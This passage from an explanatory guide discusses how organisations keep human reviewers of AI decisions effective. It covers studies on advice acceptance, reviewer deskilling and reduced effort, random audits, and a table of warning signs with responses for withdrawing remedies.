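This design needs many decision-makers. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of people who grow more inclined to agree with an algorithm, it needed at least 175 to give a more accurate overall estimate than randomising by case, even when past exposure had a strong effect. When the effect was weak, it needed more than 3,600. A smaller organisation can randomly divide its reviewers into two groups and compare them month by month to see whether the benefit is fading, though this won't show why.

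People can also become less willing to take good advice because there is so much of it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions. One group got AI advice on every decision. For the other, the AI answered "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions, and the instructions said that it would advise only when its advice was likely to help. All the advice was sound, and nobody learned whether their decisions were right.

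On the last two decisions, people who rated their own financial skills highly accepted 53% of the advice if the AI had advised them on only some decisions, and 38% if it had advised them on every one. Most of the difference came from a decline among those who always got advice. When their initial answer was wrong, they accepted the advice 57% of the time early on but only 41% later. Other participants tended to accept less advice when the AI gave it only sometimes (68% against 73%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

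Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the benefit to reduced mental effort, but in their own analysis this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. The result also depends on only 115 self-rated experts. Even so, it gives some support to hiding the AI's recommendation from experienced reviewers on the low-confidence cases that a threshold sends them. It is also a reason to analyse experienced reviewers' results separately from those of newer staff.

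### When reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer who used to see 1,000 cases a month and now sees 150 gets less practice, and none of it on ordinary cases. Evidence of lost skill comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland, where doctors used an AI that drew boxes round suspicious growths during colonoscopies. The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* reports that doctors found growths in about 28% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced the AI, and in about 22% of those they performed without it afterwards.

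The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the decline. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* reports that the study covered 1,443 procedures without AI, and that some experts blame tiredness, since the doctors' total workload had also grown. The effect on reviewers could be smaller or larger, because the doctors were using an AI on many patients, whereas a threshold removes cases from reviewers entirely.

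Reviewers who make less effort can look much like reviewers with less skill. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an older field experiment by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 CVs using AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each CV and were less accurate than those with the worse one. An organisation that upgrades its AI should therefore test its reviewers again, even if nothing else has changed.

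Reviewers can stay in practice with little extra work by doing the random audit themselves. If ten reviewers share 300 audit cases a quarter, each judges two or three ordinary cases a week without seeing the AI's answer. The audit also measures how accurate they are without the AI. Each reviewer's 30 cases are too few to grade that person, since someone who gets 80% right could easily have a true accuracy anywhere between about 63% and 90%. But the team's 300 cases are enough to reveal a large decline in its accuracy.

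### Warning signs and when to withdraw a remedy

Organisations have little experience to draw on when checking remedies in use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI in medicine, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in practice. It is best to agree before launch on what would justify withdrawing a remedy, because people who have spent a year introducing one will find reasons to keep it. Unless someone is in danger, the organisation can first withdraw the remedy from a random half of the reviewers and see whether their decisions get better or worse.

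| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The audit finds more errors among automatic cases than the agreed limit | The AI is overconfident, or new kinds of case have appeared | Send the affected cases to reviewers and recalibrate. Withdraw the threshold if the next audit is still over the limit |
| The AI sends fewer cases to reviewers, though the incoming cases look the same | The AI has become more confident without becoming more accurate | Check calibration and bring the next audit forward |
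| Harmful overrides fall, but the helpful overrides lost cost more | The remedy discourages all overriding | Shorten the form, or show accuracy by type of case. Withdraw the remedy if the next check gives the same result |
| Reviewers rarely override and miss most planted errors | Approval fatigue, or too much faith in a high accuracy figure | Send fewer cases and take down the overall figure |
| Overrides rise sharply while audit results stay the same | Reviewers have lost trust after a visible error | Show the AI's recent record and explain the error |
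| The displayed accuracy no longer matches the audit | The AI or the mix of cases has changed | Take the figure down at once and recalculate it |
| Reviewers become less accurate on cases they judge alone | Too little practice, or less effort | Give them more unaided cases and retrain them. Lower the threshold if they are now worse than the AI on the cases they receive |
| Recorded reasons become identical or don't match the files | The form has become a routine | Check a sample and discuss it with reviewers. Withdraw the form if it neither improves decisions nor leads to repairs |
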